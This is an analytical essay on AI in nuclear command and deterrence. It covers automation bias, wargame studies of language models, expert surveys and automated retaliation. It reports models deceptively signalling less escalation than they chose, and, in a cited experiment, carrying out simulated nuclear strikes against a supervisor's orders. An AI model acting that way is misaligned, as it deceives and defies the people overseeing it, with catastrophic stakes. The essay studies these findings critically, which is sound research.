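*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. The doctors had also been using AI for only a few months,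 whereas warning officers might work with a model for years.

Nuclear officers would have even fewer chances than doctors to notice in their daily work that their judgement was declining. A doctor sometimes learns later that a growth was missed, but an officer who has agreed with a warning model on every quiet night for five years has almost no evidence of whether either of them could recognise an attack. Those years of agreement may still feel like a reason to trust the model.

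Skill also makes an officer's objections more credible. An officer who can show from the raw data that a track doesn't move like a missile gives superiors an argument they can examine, while one with only a vague doubt will struggle to challenge a stated probability. If a military replaces experienced analysts with fewer people who monitor software, it may lose both the expertise to find an error and the seniority to insist that others take it seriously.

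### Whether training and caution can reduce the bias

Horowitz replies that automation bias should decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The survey experiment gives this some support, since the bias stopped growing among participants who knew the most about AI. Horowitz also notes that militaries are often conservative about adopting new technology. Karakaev's remarks and the Pentagon's initial indifference to AI in nuclear policy are consistent with this, though a commander may sound more cautious in public than his organisation is in practice.

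Training has a mixed record. In the study of two-person crews, teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That result would be valuable for nuclear warning if it held for officers, because a commission error, such as confirming a false alarm, could start a war. An omission error, such as missing a real attack, would matter less, at least to a state whose forces could survive the attack.

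Making people answerable for their decisions may also help. In another experiment by the same group, published in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*, students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The airline pilots didn't respond significantly to the same kind of instruction, but pilots who already felt personally responsible checked the automation more often. Nuclear officers presumably feel very responsible, but whether that makes them more sceptical depends on what they expect to answer for. An officer who fears punishment for missing an attack may find it safer to agree with the machine.

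Training can make matters worse if it encourages officers to trust the system, as the Patriot crews' training did. A better programme would insert false alarms and missed attacks into exercises without warning, so that officers learned how the model failed and practised contradicting it, and would reward correct objections. Simulated failures can only include faults that the trainers have thought of, so they do less to prepare officers for new ones.

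Procedures could protect judgement without relying on each officer's character. Officers could record their own assessment before seeing the model's, as participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such steps take time, and a government might abandon them in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

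## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If officials tend to accept a machine's advice, it matters what that advice would be. To try to find out, researchers have put language models into simulated nuclear crises. Nuclear weapons were used in nearly every game of the best-known experiment, but its rules rewarded escalation, and other researchers have got quite different results.

### How the experiments work

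The researcher writes a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and tells the model that it leads one of them or advises its leader. The model usually chooses from a list of actions that runs from concessions to a nuclear strike. If the game has several turns, a program works out the consequences, reports them to the players and prompts them for another move. Each action has a score or category for how escalatory it is, so the researcher can compare different models, or the same model under different conditions.

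*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each game had eight AI-controlled countries and began either in peacetime or after an invasion or cyberattack. All five models escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, but peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

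### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reported a more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

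Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move and then made their own without knowing what the rival had chosen. Each player gave a public signal and picked an action, which didn't have to match the signal. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action had a score, but the models were given only descriptions. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

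Payne counted an action as nuclear use if it scored at least 450, the score for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. Nuclear use occurred in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

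| Level | Hidden score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice because a rule that simulated accidents escalated GPT-5.2's actions. The rule gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps, and the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen scored 950 and 725. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions how this rule shaped the headlines. Some coverage also misunderstood the rule. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reported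 that the models had escalated further than their own reasoning supported in 86 per cent of games, but the program had caused that extra escalation.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use, because the actions scoring 850 and 950 are threats against cities rather than strikes. Payne reports three occasions when a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the figure may include games in which no nuclear weapon was used.

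The study is also small. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 attempts, but a model with a 19 per cent chance of starting one each time would have the same record about 5 per cent of the time. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

### Deception, restraint and deadlines

Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals about three quarters of the time, and Gemini's half the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but once it moved into the lower nuclear range, its action went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, but his appendices are inconsistent about whether a player saw its rival's signal before moving. If players saw signals only after moving, a false signal could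 affect the sender's reputation but couldn't disguise that turn's move.

One of his main examples of cunning is also doubtful. He says GPT-5.2 used a reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini with a devastating strike. But on that turn, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose the same action, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight conciliatory actions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

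The models showed some restraint at the top of the scale. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them, and GPT-5.2 wrote that its strikes should avoid population centres.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight in games with a time limit. Payne suggests that its training, in which people rate a model's answers, created a reluctance to escalate that enough pressure could overcome. He can't test this without access to OpenAI's training records. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them, which threatened the player with annihilation, the overthrow of its government or the loss of everything in dispute.

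### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. An all-out nuclear attack could therefore win, unless both sides launched one in the same turn. Threats against cities earned little territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so players had an incentive to use one.

The wording of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. One told players that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and others warned repeatedly against appearing weak. Claude still opened the first of these scenarios by returning to pre-crisis positions, on the grounds that its intelligence reports might be wrong, so the wording didn't determine everything. But a model that escalates after such a prompt may simply be following instructions.

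Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, came closest to a replication in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let the models write their own moves and set their own goals. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

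League and Dawson changed both the menu and the assigned goal from Payne's design and ran each version only a few times, so they don't know which change mattered. They propose running a single model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying both. If nuclear use depended mainly on the assigned goal, Payne's results would reflect his game more than the models.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear war games, put more weight on the models' training data. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This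 explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model might have learned a great deal of coercive reasoning and apply it only when a game gives it something to win.

### Larger tests with different questions

A much larger study found that models rarely recommended nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do, and collected about 380,000 answers. The 76 escalation scenarios offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and nearly all of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

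Payne's 95 per cent is so much higher than 1.9 per cent partly because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne lists 28 choices at the level of nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that far on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent, which is still well above 1.9 per cent. But a small risk on each turn also adds up over a long crisis. If each side had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, there would be nuclear use in roughly 45 per cent of games of average length, about 16 turns.

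Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

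Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model might therefore escalate in an experiment but refuse to advise in a real crisis. It has nothing to lose in either case. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by Jacobs, suspects that models may not understand "stakes" as people do, which would be a problem in real crises as well as in experiments.

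Newer models have superseded all of those in Payne's tournament and the 2024 experiments, and the findings may not carry over. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district. The model struck in 27 of 32 trials when the civilians there were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, didn't show this pattern. One person's test is weak evidence about either model, but it is a reason to doubt that results for one model apply to related models.

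### Comparison with human players

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but those standards come from leaders' real decisions, and people behave differently in war games than they do in power. League and Dawson say that games give human players a strong bias towards action. To show that models are unusually aggressive, a researcher would have to compare them with people given the same scenario, menu of options and rules. The models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but that would not be unusual if human players had done so in 90 per cent.

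*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the main study with a human comparison, compared models with national security experts in a two-move crisis game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models were sometimes more aggressive, depending on which model was used and whether it wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated the team's moves. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

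### Making the choice and advising the person who makes it

In the experiments by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, models made the decisions, which no government proposes to let them do with nuclear weapons. These experiments are most relevant to a system acting without supervision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more worrying result from an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which models carried out simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

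Payne's own concern is the advice that models give. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use such models to support decisions. Jensen and colleagues' study is closer to this use because its models made recommendations, though nobody had to decide whether to follow them. The effect of bad advice depends on how often a leader accepts it, and people often defer to machines. It also depends on what the leader would have done without the advice. A model that sometimes recommended nuclear threats could still reduce the danger if the leader it advised would otherwise have made them more often.

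Two of the findings would matter even if leaders were fairly sceptical. An adviser that never suggested a concession, like the models in Payne's games, could give a leader a list of options without one. A leader who asked only once would see a single confident answer, without learning that the same model might have answered differently a minute later.

### Using models to prepare for a crisis

Military planners could still learn something from models that behave this way. Analysts can run hundreds of simulated crises in hours, changing one condition at a time, while games with human players take months. Payne hopes to use such simulations to test how stable a deterrence arrangement is. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that AI's main value here is helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

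Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models in supporting roles. A model could write background reports for a game, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions. They object to treating games between models as evidence about human leaders. League and Dawson agree with that objection but think the models are worth studying as well, since people and AI may make future decisions together.

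An odd recommendation from a model, such as a nuclear demonstration, does little harm in planning, because planners can run the game again, reword the scenario, try another model and ask experienced officers what they would do. Rerunning the game isn't enough on its own, because a biased model will give biased answers every time. League and Dawson saw this in their Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

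A leader in a real crisis would have little time for any of these checks. The events would probably be unlike anything in the model's training data. There would also be a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became most aggressive when it faced one.

Planning can still affect decisions in a crisis, however, because an American president would choose mostly from options prepared in advance. If planners had used a model that overlooked concessions, it could influence the president's choice even if nobody used AI during the crisis.

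## Arguments that AI need not destabilise nuclear deterrence

Nearly all analysts oppose letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. They disagree more about using AI for warning and advice, and some think it could make nuclear war less likely.

### What experts think

Surveys give some support to the claim that most analysts consider AI destabilising. In *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts, interviewed 14 decision-makers and concluded that AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre in flight, destabilise nuclear deterrence. VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, summarised the pair's 2020 presentation in *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*. According to the summary, the vast majority of respondents called all three technologies destabilising and ranked hypersonic missiles as the most disruptive. The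 summary puts the number of experts at 427, so the sample size is unclear. The survey also treated AI as a single technology, so an expert who feared drones that hunt for missiles and one who feared automated launch could have given the same answer.

A newer American survey used more specific questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent agreed that AI should not autonomously control NC3. The 111 respondents (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) included former under secretaries and retired senior officers.

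Only 42 of the survey's respondents, specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons, answered the detailed nuclear questions. Of these, 76 per cent thought AI would affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, but that figure doesn't separate good effects from bad ones. Asked for their top three risks, 62 per cent included faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Those answers show which dangers worry specialists most, but not whether they think the dangers outweigh the benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supported the survey.

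Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus on this point. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that most people who think about AI and nuclear weapons first imagine leaders handing the decision to use those weapons to a machine.

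There is much less agreement about warning and decision support. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, though they would always keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a roundtable of specialists in February 2026 found both risks to address in NC3 and ways AI might reduce nuclear danger.

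For these uses, the claim about "most analysts" therefore rests mainly on the balance of published work, which is a weak guide to expert opinion because people who worry about a danger are more likely to write about it. Horowitz also thinks much of this literature relies on strongly negative assumptions about how states will respond to uncertainty.

### Better warning and more time

AI could help leaders by detecting launches sooner and more accurately. Missiles are getting faster, which leaves less time to decide, and Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner could restore some of that time. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate thought. A few more minutes might let a president rely more on deliberate thought.

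It is easier to test whether AI would raise fewer false alarms than whether it would miss fewer attacks, because every day without an attack is a chance to check for false alarms. Developers could run a model beside the existing system without letting it affect decisions. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). After ten years without one, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that λ was below about 0.3, or roughly one false alarm every three years. They could speed up the test by replaying old sensor data that the model hadn't trained on. Thirty years of such data without a false alarm would lower the limit to about 0.1.

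No similar test exists for missed attacks, because nobody has recorded a real attack. Developers can also reduce false alarms by raising the amount of evidence required before the model reports an attack, which makes it more likely to miss one. A model that hardly ever reports anything might therefore have an excellent record over many years in which no attack occurs.

A state could avoid this problem by using the model only to identify possible false alarms from existing sensors. For instance, the model might recognise sunlight on clouds and recommend that the officer wait. Its worst error would then be to classify a real attack as a false alarm, which matters less to a state with submarines at sea than to one with vulnerable missiles.

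Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI's ability to process large amounts of data is less useful against a rival with a small arsenal. Fast conventional weapons could also cancel out any minutes AI saves.

### Why militaries might adopt AI slowly

Horowitz argues that many predictions of disaster require states to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation and officers want weapons that work, so neither has much reason to accept a warning model that fails in unfamiliar conditions. He says that doubts about whether anyone can fully test AI in critical systems are already a key obstacle to the American military adopting it.

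American decisions about bombers give his argument some support. In 2016, while the B-21 was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he liked having a "man in the loop", especially because the plane would carry nuclear weapons. The United States chose not to develop an uncrewed nuclear version.

Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" to his argument. In 2018, Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that people dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

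The desire for control may also push some leaders towards automation. A dictator who distrusts his officers might worry that they would disobey a launch order or turn their weapons on him. He may want to remove the pilot from a bomber because a person can use judgement, which is the same reason an American general may want to keep one.

Careful testing also requires people who understand what they are testing. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of dependence on the companies selling AI. Militaries may still be cautious about formal changes to nuclear command, but officials without this expertise could overlook a language model introduced through ordinary office software.

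### Making retaliation more certain

Nuclear retaliation works only if some weapons survive and the order reaches them. In an invented example, a state's weapons have a 0.9 chance of surviving an attack, but the order has only a 0.5 chance of getting through, so the chance of retaliation is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If better missiles raised the chance of survival to 0.99, the chance of retaliation would rise only to about 0.50. If better communications instead raised the order's chance of getting through to 0.9, it would rise to 0.81.

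AI could make a state's communications network more reliable by finding its weaknesses and routing messages around damaged links. A leader confident that retaliation would work could wait out a doubtful warning, and an adversary would have less reason to attack. Horowitz adds that uncrewed bombers or submarines, which could stay out for months, might give a state with few nuclear weapons a more reliable second strike. But an uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to deal with a malfunction or question a strange order.

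The main drawback is added complexity. According to the theory of "normal accidents", failures are hard to avoid in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on each other. If one program managed every communication route, a fault could close them all. If this happened 5 per cent of the time in the example above, retaliation would still work with probability 0.81 × 0.95, or about 0.77, far better than the original 0.45. The objection is therefore stronger against software that could contribute to a mistaken launch than against software that only maintains communications.

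How much complexity a state should accept depends partly on why one thinks the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. Horowitz says that people who credit luck will see adding AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training will find the risk more manageable.

### Deception and the disarming strike

A state considering a disarming first strike needs to know where almost all of its rival's weapons are. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI need not make those weapons easier to find. It can help a state search for hidden forces, but it can also help the rival deceive the searcher. A commander could then never be sure that the information about the rival's forces was accurate.

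Suppose that the defender has 20 mobile missile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 0.99 chance of finding and destroying each. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Suppose also that there is a 0.3 chance that the defender has fooled the search with decoys or false radio traffic, in which case some launchers would survive. The chance of destroying all 20 then falls to 0.7 × 0.82, or about 0.57. Better sensors could not raise it above 0.7 unless they also exposed the deception. Since a single surviving missile could destroy a city, the attacker would be taking an enormous risk.

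This kind of deception also avoids much of the commitment problem that makes cyber threats hard to believe, because a state can announce that it has hundreds of decoys without revealing which launchers are real.

But uncertainty deters only an attacker that recognises it. Horowitz points to research showing that overconfidence makes war and miscalculation more likely. A leader who believed the 0.99 figure and ignored the possibility of deception might attack and provoke the retaliation he thought he had prevented.

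The defender is also uncertain whether its decoys work. If it suspects that its rival can see through them, it may prepare to launch on warning or delegate launch authority. The same methods could also mislead the sensors that a state relies on to confirm that it is not under attack. Geist's argument is therefore more convincing for deception that hides retaliatory forces than for deception that affects early-warning systems.

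### Tracking mobile missiles and submarines

Many analysts fear that AI will make it possible to find the weapons that guarantee retaliation. Drones could follow truck-mounted missile launchers, and software could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to track the launchers almost continuously. At sea, sensors could watch for submarines in narrow passages such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project, set out to build ocean datasets and train AI to track better than people can. If a state lost confidence in its submarines or mobile missiles, it might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

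Horowitz lays out this argument and then gives reasons to doubt it. A missile may miss a launcher even if the attacker knows where it is, because the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could travel 20 kilometres in the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 44 warheads for one launcher.

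If a weapon arrives in five minutes, the launcher can move only about 3.3 kilometres, and the area where it could be shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further, and a weapon that received new directions in flight might not need to cover the whole area. AI tracking is therefore most threatening when combined with fast weapons based nearby. Even then, the attacker would have to track and hit launchers across a large country at the same time, while the defender tried to hide them.

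Submarines are hard to find for different reasons. An underwater drone searching for them must be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but it has limited room for batteries and equipment. It also can't easily send its findings through water. British and Chinese submarines should be easier to find because they have to pass through known narrow passages, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even those passages would require an enormous number of sensors.

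He acknowledges that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. Rapid progress in software is a serious possibility, since the median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the Institute for Security and Technology survey was 2032. Better software wouldn't by itself make batteries last longer or underwater communication faster. But a government might still take dangerous precautions if it mistakenly believed its submarines had become detectable.

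### Trust that changes over time

Horowitz's framework suggests that optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times. It compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides adoption into three periods.

| Period | Trust compared with performance | Main nuclear danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Trust is too high | Officers accept a false alarm, or leaders take risks because they trust flawed tracking |
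| Trust gap | Trust is too low | Officers ignore a good model that could have exposed a false alarm |
| Calibration | Trust matches performance | Errors continue, but people know roughly when to expect them |

Operators might believe a warning model is right 99 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. After an embarrassing failure, developers might improve it to 98 per cent, but the operators might now believe it is right only 70 per cent of the time. Horowitz considers the first situation the most dangerous for strategic stability. He illustrates the second, a trust gap, with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In a survey almost a decade ago, soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

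The risk a state takes also depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that trusts its submarines to survive gains little from automating its warning or response, but one that expects an attack to destroy its leaders and weapons may think faster automation is worth the danger. Horowitz therefore thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its perceived weakness in conventional forces.

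The risk also depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly, militaries may decide it isn't ready, and if it improves quickly, it may become reliable before they depend on it. The danger is greatest at a pace between these, when enthusiasm leads militaries to use AI before developers have solved its safety problems.

The framework is plausible, but the final period may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they soon find out whether it rained, but a nuclear officer would get no such feedback about missed attacks. Operators could gain experience and confidence without getting better at judging how far to trust the system. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust might be useful as protection against automation bias.

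He also accepts that adoption won't always follow this order. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations, and an accident can make an organisation abandon a system it had begun to trust. He doesn't claim to have tested the framework. Militaries have only just begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain, and he says it's hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about the effect on stability. The framework does make a testable prediction, and it would look much weaker if states with secure submarines took the greatest risks with nuclear AI.

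To improve calibration, Horowitz recommends training everyone from early-warning operators to senior officials in what AI can and can't do. He also proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which rivals would share information about their autonomous systems. If one of those systems malfunctioned, the other side might be more willing to believe it was an accident. Among the nuclear and related specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 72 per cent wanted confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about its use in NC3. But governments may refuse to share details that would help a rival improve its own AI.

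### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Automated retaliation takes the case for more certain retaliation to its extreme. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, reportedly worked only after someone switched it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, so on this account a person still made the final choice. Schwartz and Horowitz say that some form of the system may remain active.

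Such a system could make leaders more patient. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning would have less reason to launch immediately if he knew that his death wouldn't prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system can't have done much to deter adversaries. Its main benefit may have been to reassure the Soviet leadership.

The two conditions for transferring authority were weaker safeguards than they seem. A nuclear accident or a terrorist's bomb in Moscow could have met both at once, by causing the explosion and cutting the link. The official in the bunker would then have had to decide, with very little information, whether a war had begun.

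In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), they reasoned that new hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might cripple American command before the president had time to order retaliation.

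This is a real problem for command, but automated launch is a risky answer. American submarines at sea would probably survive such an attack, so the difficulty is getting an order to them. Better communications could help, as could sealed instructions like those British submarine commanders carry. Perimeter used fixed rules and waited for an explosion, whereas an AI system that acted on signs of an approaching attack would have all the problems of AI early warning, without a person to reject a false alarm.

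### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

A state might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could destroy his own country. If a computer will launch the weapons automatically, the adversary can't count on him to change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in the United Kingdom.

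The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a second version, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin would control the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Intelligence agencies in the story confirmed that the order was real. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both nuclear versions, in random order.

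The table shows how participants' answers changed when the same threat was automated instead of under human control. "Not significant" means the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
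| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first experiment that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the other two experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect, and a real system might allow someone to override the computer's decision.

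Explicit nuclear threats had a clear effect even without automation. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after Putin's vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not. Explicit threats also had a downside for Russia, because they increased public support for British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

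The results for MPs are harder to interpret. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia, although they didn't think it made nuclear use significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or found backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also a questionnaire about an imaginary war, in which participants knew that the automated system existed, whereas Russia would have to convince real governments that it did. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the effects as meaningful but modest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

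### Why a more credible threat can be more dangerous

An automated threat can deter more effectively and still make nuclear war more likely. In a hypothetical version of the Estonian crisis, Putin controls the weapons himself, NATO intervenes with probability 0.5, and if it does, he carries out his threat with probability 0.1. The risk of nuclear use is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If a computer would instead carry out the threat with probability 0.9, NATO's chance of intervening might fall to 0.2, but the risk would rise to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Automation would reduce the risk only if the chance of intervention fell below about 0.056.

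The computer could also launch when NATO had done nothing. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking something else for a NATO attack, the chance of at least one such mistake in a 60-day crisis is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 0.058. That is higher than the original risk of 0.05, even if the threat deters NATO completely.

A leader who controls the weapons can recognise an error, accept an explanation or lose his nerve. Automation removes those chances to stop, which makes the threat more believable. Fear of an accident may also help the state making the threat, because an adversary that expects a malfunction has another reason to back down.

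Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building automated launch systems. They expect most leaders to reject them, but think a state losing a conventional war or fearing the destruction of its leadership might be tempted. Such a state might also falsely claim to have automated its weapons, to frighten its adversary without taking the risk of automating them. They suggest that governments threaten sanctions against any state that develops automated launch, strengthen their own second-strike forces and negotiate a binding ban. Verifying a ban would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, because states are unlikely to let rivals inspect their launch software.
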